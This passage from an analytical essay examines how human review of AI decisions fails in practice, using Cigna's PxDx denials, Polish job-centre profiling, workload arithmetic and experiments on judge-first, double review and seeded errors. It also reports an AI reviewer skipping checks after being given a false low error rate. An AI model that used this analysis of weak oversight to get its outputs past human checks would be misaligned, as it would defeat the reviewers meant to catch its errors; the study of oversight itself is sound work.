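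Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to approve without checking. Sánchez explains that under malpractice law, a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. The second mistake is more conspicuous, because an override leaves a record of one person disagreeing with a tool the employer paid for, while a director who follows the system has done what most colleagues would have done.

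The law offers reviewers little certainty so far. According to a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England had just received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than that the system produced it. If employers took this seriously, reviewers could no longer approve a recommendation without having to defend the decision.

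### Cigna's denials

The best-known field case is PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by the US insurer Cigna. According to ProPublica, the software compared the diagnosis on a doctor's bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test or procedure acceptable. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a medical director for denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

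One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds. The directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

The same director had signed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

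Cigna (2023) called the media portrayal of PxDx inaccurate. In a fuller reply, Cigna describes it as simple software that matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, without AI or algorithms. Cigna says that the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, and that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. Medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, and a treating doctor can appeal a denial or resubmit the claim with an updated code. Cigna also says that most patients pay nothing extra after such a denial, that the savings go to its clients, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

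This reply is partly persuasive, since PxDx does not write reasoned explanations and a denied bill is less dangerous than a refused drug. But the 94% figure is irrelevant to the question of review, because doctors signed only the other 6%. Cigna's best defence is probably that coverage for these services depends entirely on the diagnosis code, so a doctor would learn nothing useful from the record. In that case, the doctor's signature added nothing to the software's decision. But if the record could have mattered, as it did for van Terheyden, the doctors could not have responded to anything in it.

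No one has published a test of how often Cigna's doctors approved wrong denials compared with right ones, so the statistical definition of rubber-stamping can't be applied directly. But a reviewer who does not see the record will approve at the same rate whatever it contains. If the former employees' account is accurate, PxDx is therefore a clear case of rubber-stamping for every error that only the record would expose.

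### The lawsuit

Cigna members sued in July 2023, alleging that PxDx had wrongly replaced the medical director's review that their health plans promised. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) narrowed the case, partly because three of the six plaintiffs could not show that PxDx had processed their insurance claims. It let others proceed with the allegation that Cigna had breached its duty to act in plan members' interests.

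Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors used the software. As Courthouse News reports, the judge found that the plain language of the plan did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge thus treated a signature without a decision behind it as no review, which matters for certification. But at that stage, the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted that it had used the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

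The allegations have yet to go to trial. Cigna and the two plaintiffs then pursuing the case reported in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to argue that the case should proceed as a class action for members, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

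### Poland's job centres

A well-documented case without batch signing comes from Polish job centres. From 2014, counsellors there entered unemployed people's answers to a set of questions into a computer, which assigned each person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get, and the third profile offered the least. Counsellors could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation.

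Researchers who studied the system attributed this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis, saying that such rules on personal data belonged in a statute. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

The low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because nobody knows how many of the profiles were wrong. Counsellors also entered the answers themselves, so one who disagreed with the likely result could have influenced it without an override. Still, the case is in some ways more worrying than Cigna's, because the computer's profile almost always stood even though the counsellors met the people concerned and had formal authority to override it.

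### What logs can show

Software that presents files to reviewers can record what they do with them. These records are useful mainly for ruling out a genuine review.

| Record | What it can reveal | Why it does not prove checking |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | A review too short for anyone to have read the file | A phone call or a slow computer also adds time |
| Documents opened | Whether the director ever displayed the pharmacy record | The director may have looked only for the number in the explanation |
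| Edits | Whether the director changed the explanation | The changes may concern only wording |
| Overrides | Whether the director ever disagrees with the system | Directors with the same override rate can catch very different numbers of errors |

An average review time of 1.2 seconds is informative because nobody can read a medical record that quickly, but an average of ten minutes would be much harder to interpret. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians override AI systems, but says researchers still have to validate this approach.

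An insurer may learn more from patterns across a director's files than from averages. A director who reads the records should usually take longer over 200 pages than over ten, and one who looks for exceptions will sometimes open pages that the explanation does not cite. If a director does neither over several hundred files, the insurer has good reason to test that director with seeded errors. The insurer should be careful about announcing these measures as targets, because directors can easily learn to open a few extra pages before signing.

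In the lawsuit against Cigna, such records settled which process had handled each claim. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter, and that the company had found no such letters for three of the plaintiffs. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that PxDx had not processed their claims. The records could not have shown what a doctor thought about a claim, which is a serious difficulty for a company that has to prove its review was real, as Uber had to.

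### Who takes the blame

The fifth premise is that the person who signs, and is therefore answerable for an error, could have prevented it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, gives a reason to doubt this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

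One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had misled them about a valve that was stuck open. A medical director with thirty seconds per file is in a similar position. The insurer chooses the AI system, the number of directors and what appears on their screens, but if a wrongful refusal harms the arthritis patient, the director's name is on the letter. Anthropic's current usage policy could reinforce this mismatch, since it holds the qualified person responsible for accuracy without giving them control over the caseload.

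Defenders of certification can reply that a patient needs a person they can challenge. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, notes that no existing framework transfers any of the accountability for a medical imaging report to software. If no person signs, an organisation may find it easier to call a wrongful refusal a technical fault for which no individual was responsible. Research summarised by In-Mind also suggests that people find it easier to communicate with a human decision-maker and think they might persuade one to change the decision.

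Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment, suggested in the RSNA press release that automation bias could decrease if users felt accountable for their own decisions. This is plausible for a director who has the time and the documents to check, but more accountability only gives a director who has neither a reason to be anxious or to follow the system because everyone else does.

The reply also assumes that the signatory can act on a complaint. In-Mind warns that if a doctor has no authority to change the system's decisions, the doctor's presence can create undeserved trust in the system. Patients may believe they have someone to persuade when they do not.

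Van Terheyden's case offers some support to both sides. The name on his letter was useful because it let reporters connect his denial with the roughly 60,000 others that the same doctor had signed in a month. But challenging Cigna's own doctors did not get his bill paid. He was helped by an independent reviewer who had signed nothing before, read his record and had the power to reverse the decision. Other members later sued the company that had designed the process, not the doctors who had signed the denials.

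A named signatory is therefore worth having, but the signature alone should not determine who is at fault. An insurer could record next to each signature how many files the director reviewed that day and which documents were available. A court or regulator could then hold the director responsible for ignoring a record they had time to read, and the insurer responsible if no one could have read it.

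## Workload and the cost of checking

The fourth premise of certification is that experts have enough time. Whether a medical director could have read a file depends partly on how many other files were waiting. Suppose an insurer receives 20,000 requests a month and a proper review takes 12 minutes, for a total of 4,000 hours. A full-time reviewer has perhaps 150 hours a month for reviews, so the insurer needs about 27 reviewers, without allowing any time for second opinions.

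Reviewing only refusals reduces the workload. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025, according to KFF. At that rate, the insurer would have 2,400 refusals a month, enough work for three or four reviewers.

The same calculation can be done for all of Medicare Advantage, where KFF counted nearly 53 million determinations in 2024. If insurers refused 12% of those, reviewing each refusal for 12 minutes would take about 1.3 million hours a year, or roughly 700 full-time doctors. The two KFF figures cover different years and kinds of request, so the true number of doctors could be a few hundred lower or higher. An industry of this size could still afford them. If 12 minutes is enough, hurried signatures on refusals probably reflect what insurers choose to spend more than a shortage of doctors.

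### How long a review takes

The few published timings suggest that 12 minutes is too short for complicated files. The UK Home Office tested an AI tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, some 50 pages or longer. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that decision-makers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group. These figures imply about 72 minutes per transcript without a summary and 49 with one. At 49 minutes, 20,000 cases a month would need 109 reviewers instead of 27, and the transcript is only one part of an asylum file.

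The saving is uncertain. Decision-makers logged their own times, on 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group. Technical specialists also checked every summary beforehand and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute saving excludes the time they spent checking. If they spent more than about 21 minutes per summary, the Home Office lost time overall. This threshold is below 23 minutes because the removed summaries saved no time. The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, and some users said this was why they saved little time.

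The tool went into regular use in April 2026. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament, states that decision-makers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. The summary can then save time only by helping them read faster. Any who read the summary instead of the evidence would save more time but see only what the system selected. The answer describes regular quality checks and plans for a feedback procedure, but no specialist check of each summary before use.

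*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an analysis of how much time AI saves, collects timings from other fields. In a randomised trial, physicians with GPT-4's help took 119 seconds longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on reasoning. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished version. The best-known figure from insurance, Cigna's 1.2 seconds, measures how fast doctors signed, so it doesn't show how long a check takes.

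### More files, same staff

The number of files can also grow faster than an insurer can hire reviewers. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito, who cites this example, writes that the number of cases multiplied by the minutes each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available minutes.

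Suppose the insurer receives three times as many requests, 60,000, and hires nobody, so directors have four minutes for each file. Suppose also that 5% of explanations are wrong and that directors detect 60% of the wrong ones in 12 minutes. If each minute of review exposes the same share of the remaining errors, they will detect only 26% in four minutes. The last column of the table adds a new AI system with half the error rate.

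| | Original volume | Triple volume | Triple volume, half the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 20,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Minutes per request | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong explanations | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Caught | 600 | 790 | 395 |
| Missed | 400 | 2,210 | 1,105 |

The better system still produces 1.5 times as many wrong explanations as before, because volume has grown more than the error rate has fallen. Even if directors kept catching 60% of them, they would miss 600 instead of 400. With four minutes per file, they miss 1,105. To keep missed errors at 400, the insurer would need a system that is wrong 0.9% of the time.

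Whether this is a deterioration depends on the measure. The share of requests with a missed error falls slightly, from 2.0% to 1.8%, so an individual patient is no worse off, but nearly three times as many people now have an error that a reviewer signed off on.

Research on patent examiners supports the assumption that reviewers are more lenient when they have less time. Naito cites a finding that when promotion reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. Hiring helps only for a while if the work keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, doubling the staff delays the overload by 2.6 years. Naito's argument concerns fields where anyone can submit work. It applies only partly to insurance, since an insurer can require authorization for fewer treatments, but a benefits agency usually has no similar way to reduce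 its applications.

If overloaded reviewers don't speed up, decisions are delayed. Under WISeR, a pilot programme in traditional Medicare that began in January 2026, technology companies process prior authorization requests in six states, and a clinician must review every denial. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that in February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Some were 23 days old, although the limit for an initial decision was three days. The contractors mostly blamed a rushed start, so the backlog doesn't prove that they had too few clinicians. Still, slow reviews can harm patients, as careless ones can.

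### When checking pays

Checking every file may not be worth the time, even when reviewers have enough of it. As a rule, a check is worth doing if the chance of an error, multiplied by the time lost if it gets through, exceeds the time the check takes. In Lijo's example, a reviewer has a short brief with nine figures from company accounts. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, so checking all nine takes 27. An error that reaches the client takes 600 minutes to put right, so the break-even error rate is 27 / 600 = 4.5%. If 5% of briefs contain an error, skipping the check loses 30 minutes per brief on average, slightly more than the check takes. If 2% do, skipping it loses only 12.

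Lijo gave these time values to an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and had it check AI-drafted briefs. When Lijo truthfully told it that 2% of the drafts were wrong, it made no lookups in about three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more it checked every line in all of them. Lijo then told it that 3% of the drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer skipped checking in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to errors valued at 135 minutes per brief.

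The experiment tested one AI model that had the costs written into its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence of how people behave. Lijo also re-analyses an experiment with human consultants on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had the model and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60.0% reached the right answer. Those without the model took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% were right. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or cared less about a mistake in an experiment than they would at work.

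A medical director is also less thorough than Lijo's AI reviewer, which found every planted error when it looked up all nine figures. If a 27-minute check catches only 40% of errors, it saves an average of 240 minutes per wrong file instead of 600, and the break-even error rate rises from 4.5% to 11.25%. By this rule, the worse an insurer's reviewers are at finding errors, the less reason it has to pay for review, although its patients may then need better protection.

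The same reasoning implies that a better AI system may not reduce the errors that reach patients. Lijo models a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error that is present and ten minutes to repair it, with an escaped error again costing 600. The reviewer chooses the checking time that keeps the total cost lowest:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts that still contain an error afterwards |
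|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |

The better system saves eight minutes per draft, but the client receives just as many errors. The client receives fewer errors only when the system's own error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer should stop checking. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how searching works, and nobody has tested this prediction on people. But an insurer that cuts review time whenever its software improves could easily produce the same pattern.

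An insurer also has to know the error rate before it can apply the rule. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%, it must audit about 67 files in a row without finding an error, or 352 to be as confident that it is below 0.85%.

### Who sets the prices

The patient has no say in any of these values. Suppose the insurer counts only its own staff time, and a wrongful refusal takes 600 minutes of it if the patient appeals and none otherwise. If patients appeal 11.5% of refusals, as they did in Medicare Advantage in 2024, a wrongful refusal takes 69 minutes on average. A 27-minute check then saves the insurer time only if more than 39% of refusals are wrong. Patients with a good case may appeal more often than others, which would lower that threshold. But the insurer's calculation still leaves out the months in which the arthritis patient's joints deteriorate.

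It also leaves out the money the insurer saves by not buying the drug. WISeR makes this conflict unusually visible, because Medicare pays the contractors a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. A contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and Medicare reduces the pay of contractors that score badly on quality. The first penalty applies only if the patient appeals. Regulators could penalize errors more reliably by auditing a random sample of refusals and fining the company for each wrongful one.

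### Review burden

The review burden is the share of an AI system's output that people must check to keep errors below the rate a company has decided to accept. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured it on six kinds of document work in financial services, including extracting fees from fund documents, reconciling accounts and summarising filings. Four AI models did each task three times in each of three setups. The first setup only asked the model to do the task. The second also required it to cite its sources and state its confidence in each item. The third added a step in which the model reread and corrected its own output.

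Ahuja set the error limit at 1% of items and assumed that reviewers would check the items with the lowest confidence first. Ahuja used half of the cases to find the confidence level at which reviewers could stop, and the other half to test whether stopping there kept errors below the limit.

| Setup | Items correct | Items people must check | Limit held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations |
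| Citations and stated confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Same, with self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

In the staffing example, with a burden of 49%, the insurer would need about 13 reviewers instead of 27. But in three of 20 configurations, more than 1% of the items were still wrong, and a company using that cut-off would not have known without checking the rest. Self-checking saved a little more review time, but the models took 2.3 times as long as in the first setup.

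The 100% figure comes more from the method than from the models' mistakes. Without stated confidence, reviewers can't tell which items to check first, so the calculation requires them to check everything. Yet the models extracted fixed fields perfectly in every setup, so checking all of those fields would have found no errors. A random audit could have justified skipping most of them. The audit would need about 300 randomly chosen items, all correct, to give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong.

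The 49% may be too low for certification. When the models summarised real filings, their stated confidence barely predicted whether they were right. Ahuja found that the probability of a correct item having higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.52, where 0.50 is no better than chance. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones. Explaining a refusal from a long medical record is probably more like summarising a filing than copying a fee from a neat form. Ahuja is a single independent author and describes the sample as modest, so the percentages are best treated as a first estimate.

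The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error in the items they check. If 3.8% of items are wrong and reviewers detect 40% of the errors, 2.3% of items are still wrong after every item has been reviewed once. A company with such reviewers could not meet a 1% limit through single review.

### Choosing which files to check

Companies that cannot check every output have to choose which ones to review. One method is to send people the outputs in which the system has the least confidence, but this misses errors made with high confidence. In the arthritis case, the system might be highly confident about the six weeks of methotrexate, and correct. No one would then review the file, although the liver damage makes the refusal wrong.

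The number of files selected for review can also depend on technical details that have little to do with quality. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister by topic, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. All eight matched human coders' labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. But a rule that sent every output with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer selected 41.0% of outputs in one version and 0.9% in another. With 20,000 insurance files and 12 minutes per review, the first rate would require 11 full-time reviewers and the second a quarter of one reviewer's time.

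In Yorke's default version, the rule selected 36.0% of the outputs, and 16.4% of those it let through still disagreed with the human label. In another version, where the model reasoned step by step, the rule selected only 0.9%, and the outputs it let through were hardly more accurate than the whole set. This may be partly because the software read the score before the model reached its final answer, and some of the human labels may also be wrong. But an insurer could make the same technical mistake and would see only that its reviewers suddenly had less to do.

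Another method is to select files for checking by their stakes. Under the break-even rule, a check that is worthwhile only above a 4.5% error rate when an error loses 600 minutes is worthwhile above 0.45% when an error loses 6,000. Anthropic's exemption for wholly favourable decisions is a simple version of this method. Selection by stakes misses errors in files that look minor, and small refusals can add up to a lot of harm across thousands of patients. It also requires someone to judge the stakes before reading the file, so they could dismiss the approval of a biologic as harmless without knowing that the record shows untreated tuberculosis.

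A random sample avoids both problems because every file has the same chance of selection, including confident errors and minor files. If the insurer samples 5% of its 20,000 files, the review takes 200 hours and gives an estimate of the whole system's error rate, though the estimate will be too low if reviewers miss errors. The sample protects few patients directly, because it will contain only about 50 of the 1,000 wrong explanations. It can also miss a concentrated fault. If the system misreads 20 files a month from one clinic, there is a 36% chance that none of them will be in the sample.

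These methods work better together. An insurer could review all the high-stakes files and those of the others in which the AI had the lowest confidence, then check a random sample of the rest to find out what the first two rules missed. The law may limit this approach for denials. Arizona and WISeR both require a person to review every denial, so insurers subject to those rules can choose only which approvals to review and which denials to examine more closely.

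Selective review may also have a hidden cost in lost skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models experts who learn by working on cases in which the AI fails and who slowly lose their skill when the AI does the work. The smallest share of cases they must work themselves to stay equally skilled is

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is the speed of learning and *γ* is the speed of forgetting. If learning and forgetting are equally fast, experts must work 83% of cases themselves when the AI fails in 20%, and 95% when it fails in 5%. For radiology, the model gives more than nine cases in ten, which would cancel most of the time that AI saves. This is theory, and the result weakens if people also learn from checking correct outputs. But an insurer that plans to halve its reviewers' caseload should test now and then whether they can still decide a file without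 the AI.

### Paying people to stay alert

Even a director with plenty of time needs a reason to check files that are almost always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school found that as AI errors become rarer, an organisation must pay more to keep its reviewers vigilant. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, which Knowledge at Wharton describes in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

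A simplified example shows why. Suppose that careful reading exposes any error in a file, that a director values the effort of reading one at $10, and that the insurer pays a bonus for every file that turns out to be right. A director who signs without reading still earns the bonus whenever the AI was right, so careful reading raises the director's expected income only by the bonus multiplied by the AI's error rate. Reading is therefore worthwhile only if the bonus is at least $10 divided by that rate, which is $200 per file if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, $1,000 at 1%, and $10,000 at 0.1%.

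More elaborate bonuses do not solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Their proof also covers pay based on spot checks or on agreement with other reviewers.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, organisations may respond by delaying the use of better AI, by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures. The article also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

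Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching planted errors. If one file in 100 contains a planted error and the director earns $1,000 for each one caught, careful reading is worth $10 per file however good the AI is. The insurer pays about $10 per file on average, compared with $1,000 under the accuracy bonus at a 1% error rate. If the director only approves or rejects each file, the insurer would also have to penalise false rejections, because otherwise a director could collect every bonus by rejecting everything.

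These models assume that reviewers weigh effort against money. They leave out other reasons many doctors would read a file carefully, such as concern for the patient or fear of losing their licence. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. Even motivated reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect.

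## Review procedures that have been tried

Besides offering bonuses to get reviewers to check, an insurer can change the order in which its medical directors see the material, what they must write before signing, and who else looks at the file. Researchers have tested several such procedures, mostly on diagnosis and visual search rather than written explanations, with mixed results.

### Judging the case first

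Under this procedure, the medical director opens the request, the record and the policy, and enters a provisional decision. The software shows the AI's recommendation and explanation only after that, and the director can then change the decision. This should reduce anchoring on the AI's figure of "6 weeks".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

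| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Decide first, wait or click | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The delaying designs undid less than half of the harm that wrong suggestions caused. Having participants decide first was not significantly better than having them wait or click. Across all the meals, the delaying designs made no real difference to how often participants chose the right ingredient (57% against 56%), and participants found them more complex.

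*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar reaction among 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, those who judged first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same.

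The radiologists who judged first also rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per X-ray, so judging first took no extra time. Directors who behaved this way would protect an insurer from wrong recommendations mainly by ignoring most recommendations they disagreed with.

Physicians were more willing to revise their answers in a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*. Seventy physicians worked through diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, not significantly different from 82%, but they did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as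 well as either group, so this trial is a poor test of whether answering first protects against wrong advice.

In the experiments with meals and X-rays, people relied less on wrong AI advice because they made their own judgment before seeing it. Whether this improves decisions overall depends on how often the AI is wrong, and an insurer may not notice when that error rate changes.

### The heart-sound trial

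In a randomised trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what happens when an AI system fails during use. They asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Of the participants, 38% were final-year medical students, 40% were doctors in supervised training and 23% were experienced physicians. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

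Each participant heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI's recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, the image on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign of malfunction. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened and classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

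Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, every mistake in the last block matched the AI's recommendation. Participants therefore agreed with the AI 42% of the time in that block, although they would have made some of these mistakes without it.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for this gap is roughly −2 to 27 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence that judging first reduces accuracy and better evidence against a large benefit.

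The participants who judged first started with better answers but gave them up. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly across the four blocks, even when the image and sound did not match. But as the AI deteriorated, they lost confidence in their first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the system.

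Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the system's reliability had declined, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Schlicker and colleagues give two possible standards for successful oversight: that people working with the AI do better than the AI alone, and that they do no worse than people without it. In the first block, participants failed to match the AI's 90%. In the other three, they beat the AI but did worse than they would have unaided.

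Beating the AI is a very low standard once the system has broken down, because a coin toss would have beaten it in the last block. Falling below the unaided standard is worse for the arthritis patient, because she would have been safer under the insurer's old procedure. But an insurer should still make the comparison with the AI alone, because if directors make a good system less accurate, their review costs money and harms patients.

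The trial has important limits. Only 11% of participants worked in cardiology, and none could examine the patient or consult other clinical information. A real system would probably fail more gradually than the one in the trial, or only for some patients. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined wrong advice with mismatched images, so the effects of order, wrong advice and mismatched images are hard to separate. The AI gave a label without written reasons, whereas a medical director can compare an explanation with a record.

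Confidence may explain why judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice among the veterinary radiologists but not among the heart-sound participants. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and rarely changed an answer. The heart-sound participants rated their listening skills at 3 out of 5 on average, and nearly half reported no professional experience. Judging first may mainly protect people who trust their first answer. That would favour experienced directors, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

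### Checking claim by claim

The insurer's software could also split an explanation into separate claims and link each one to its source. For the arthritis refusal, the director would compare "at least 12 weeks" with the policy and "6 weeks" with the pharmacy record, and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. This should stop a director from approving an explanation just because it sounds right as a whole.

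Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a similar procedure for reviewing software written by AI. The team lists the claims a reviewer has to establish and, where possible, pairs each with a test or other check that could prove it false. It also marks the claims that still need expert judgement. In Jarmak's view, an explanation should count as evidence only if it makes one of these checks possible.

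The experiments described earlier offer some support, since readers judged a chatbot's claims better when they could follow links to the underlying results. But splitting up advice does not guarantee closer scrutiny. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice broken down by the type of data behind it. The presentation changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Between the two most extreme conditions, for each percentage point by which participants followed right advice more often, they rejected wrong advice 0.88 points less often.

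Because that AI was right 75% of the time, such a change would still raise overall accuracy. An insurer could likewise introduce a claim-by-claim display that improves its directors' decisions on average but lets more wrong explanations through.

A list of claims omits whatever the AI omitted, so it also needs a fixed question that does not depend on the AI's text, such as "Why did the treatment stop?" If each lookup takes three minutes, as in Lijo's example, checking the two claims takes six minutes. Searching for an exception could take much longer.

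### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

In double review, two directors judge the same refusal without seeing each other's verdict. If they disagree, a third decides. EU law requires two people to confirm a biometric match. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two make different mistakes.

Suppose each of the first two directors detects 40% of wrong explanations and rejects 2% of sound ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Among 1,000 explanations, of which 50 are wrong, at least one of them will reject 32 of the wrong ones, compared with 20 for a single director. They will disagree on about 61 explanations. If the third director settles all of those correctly, 18 wrong explanations will be approved, compared with 30 under a single director.

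The insurer pays for about 1,061 extra reviews to catch 12 more errors. At 12 minutes per review, that is nearly 18 hours for each additional error, compared with 10 hours for each error the first director catches. If both directors read the same misleading explanation and miss the same errors, the extra reviews catch no additional errors.

According to Becker and colleagues, one experiment found that having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, and another found that it did not. They warn that double reading may be too expensive in practice.

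Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue that adding reviewers is not enough in scientific peer review, because an early judgement can anchor later ones and each reviewer's opinion still counts even if the reasons for it are poor. They propose, but do not test, having someone independent check whether a consequential judgement is clear and supported by evidence before it can influence the decision.

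The second director would probably do better to work from the record and the policy alone, with the adjudicator comparing the two directors' reasons afterwards. Checking the first director's reasons would be faster for an insurer than repeating the review, but the second director would then start from a finished text, which carries the same risk of anchoring as the AI's explanation.

### Seeded errors with feedback

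Seeded errors can help keep reviewers alert as well as measure their accuracy. The insurer places a file with a known fault in the queue and tells the director right after the review whether they caught it. Airports use projected threats partly for this purpose. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that these make threats less rare and give security officers feedback that real threats almost never provide.

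Becker and colleagues had 102 students search displays of letters for a T. Ten percent of the ordinary displays contained a T, and the students received no feedback on them. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback for every 250 ordinary ones, either scattered among them or together in one block. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays without a noticeable increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

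The improvement seems to come less from the feedback than from the impression that targets are common. Caruso and colleagues explain that feedback on ordinary work may even worsen performance, because most of it confirms that there was nothing to find. An insurer should therefore give feedback on seeded files but not congratulate directors each time they approve a sound explanation.

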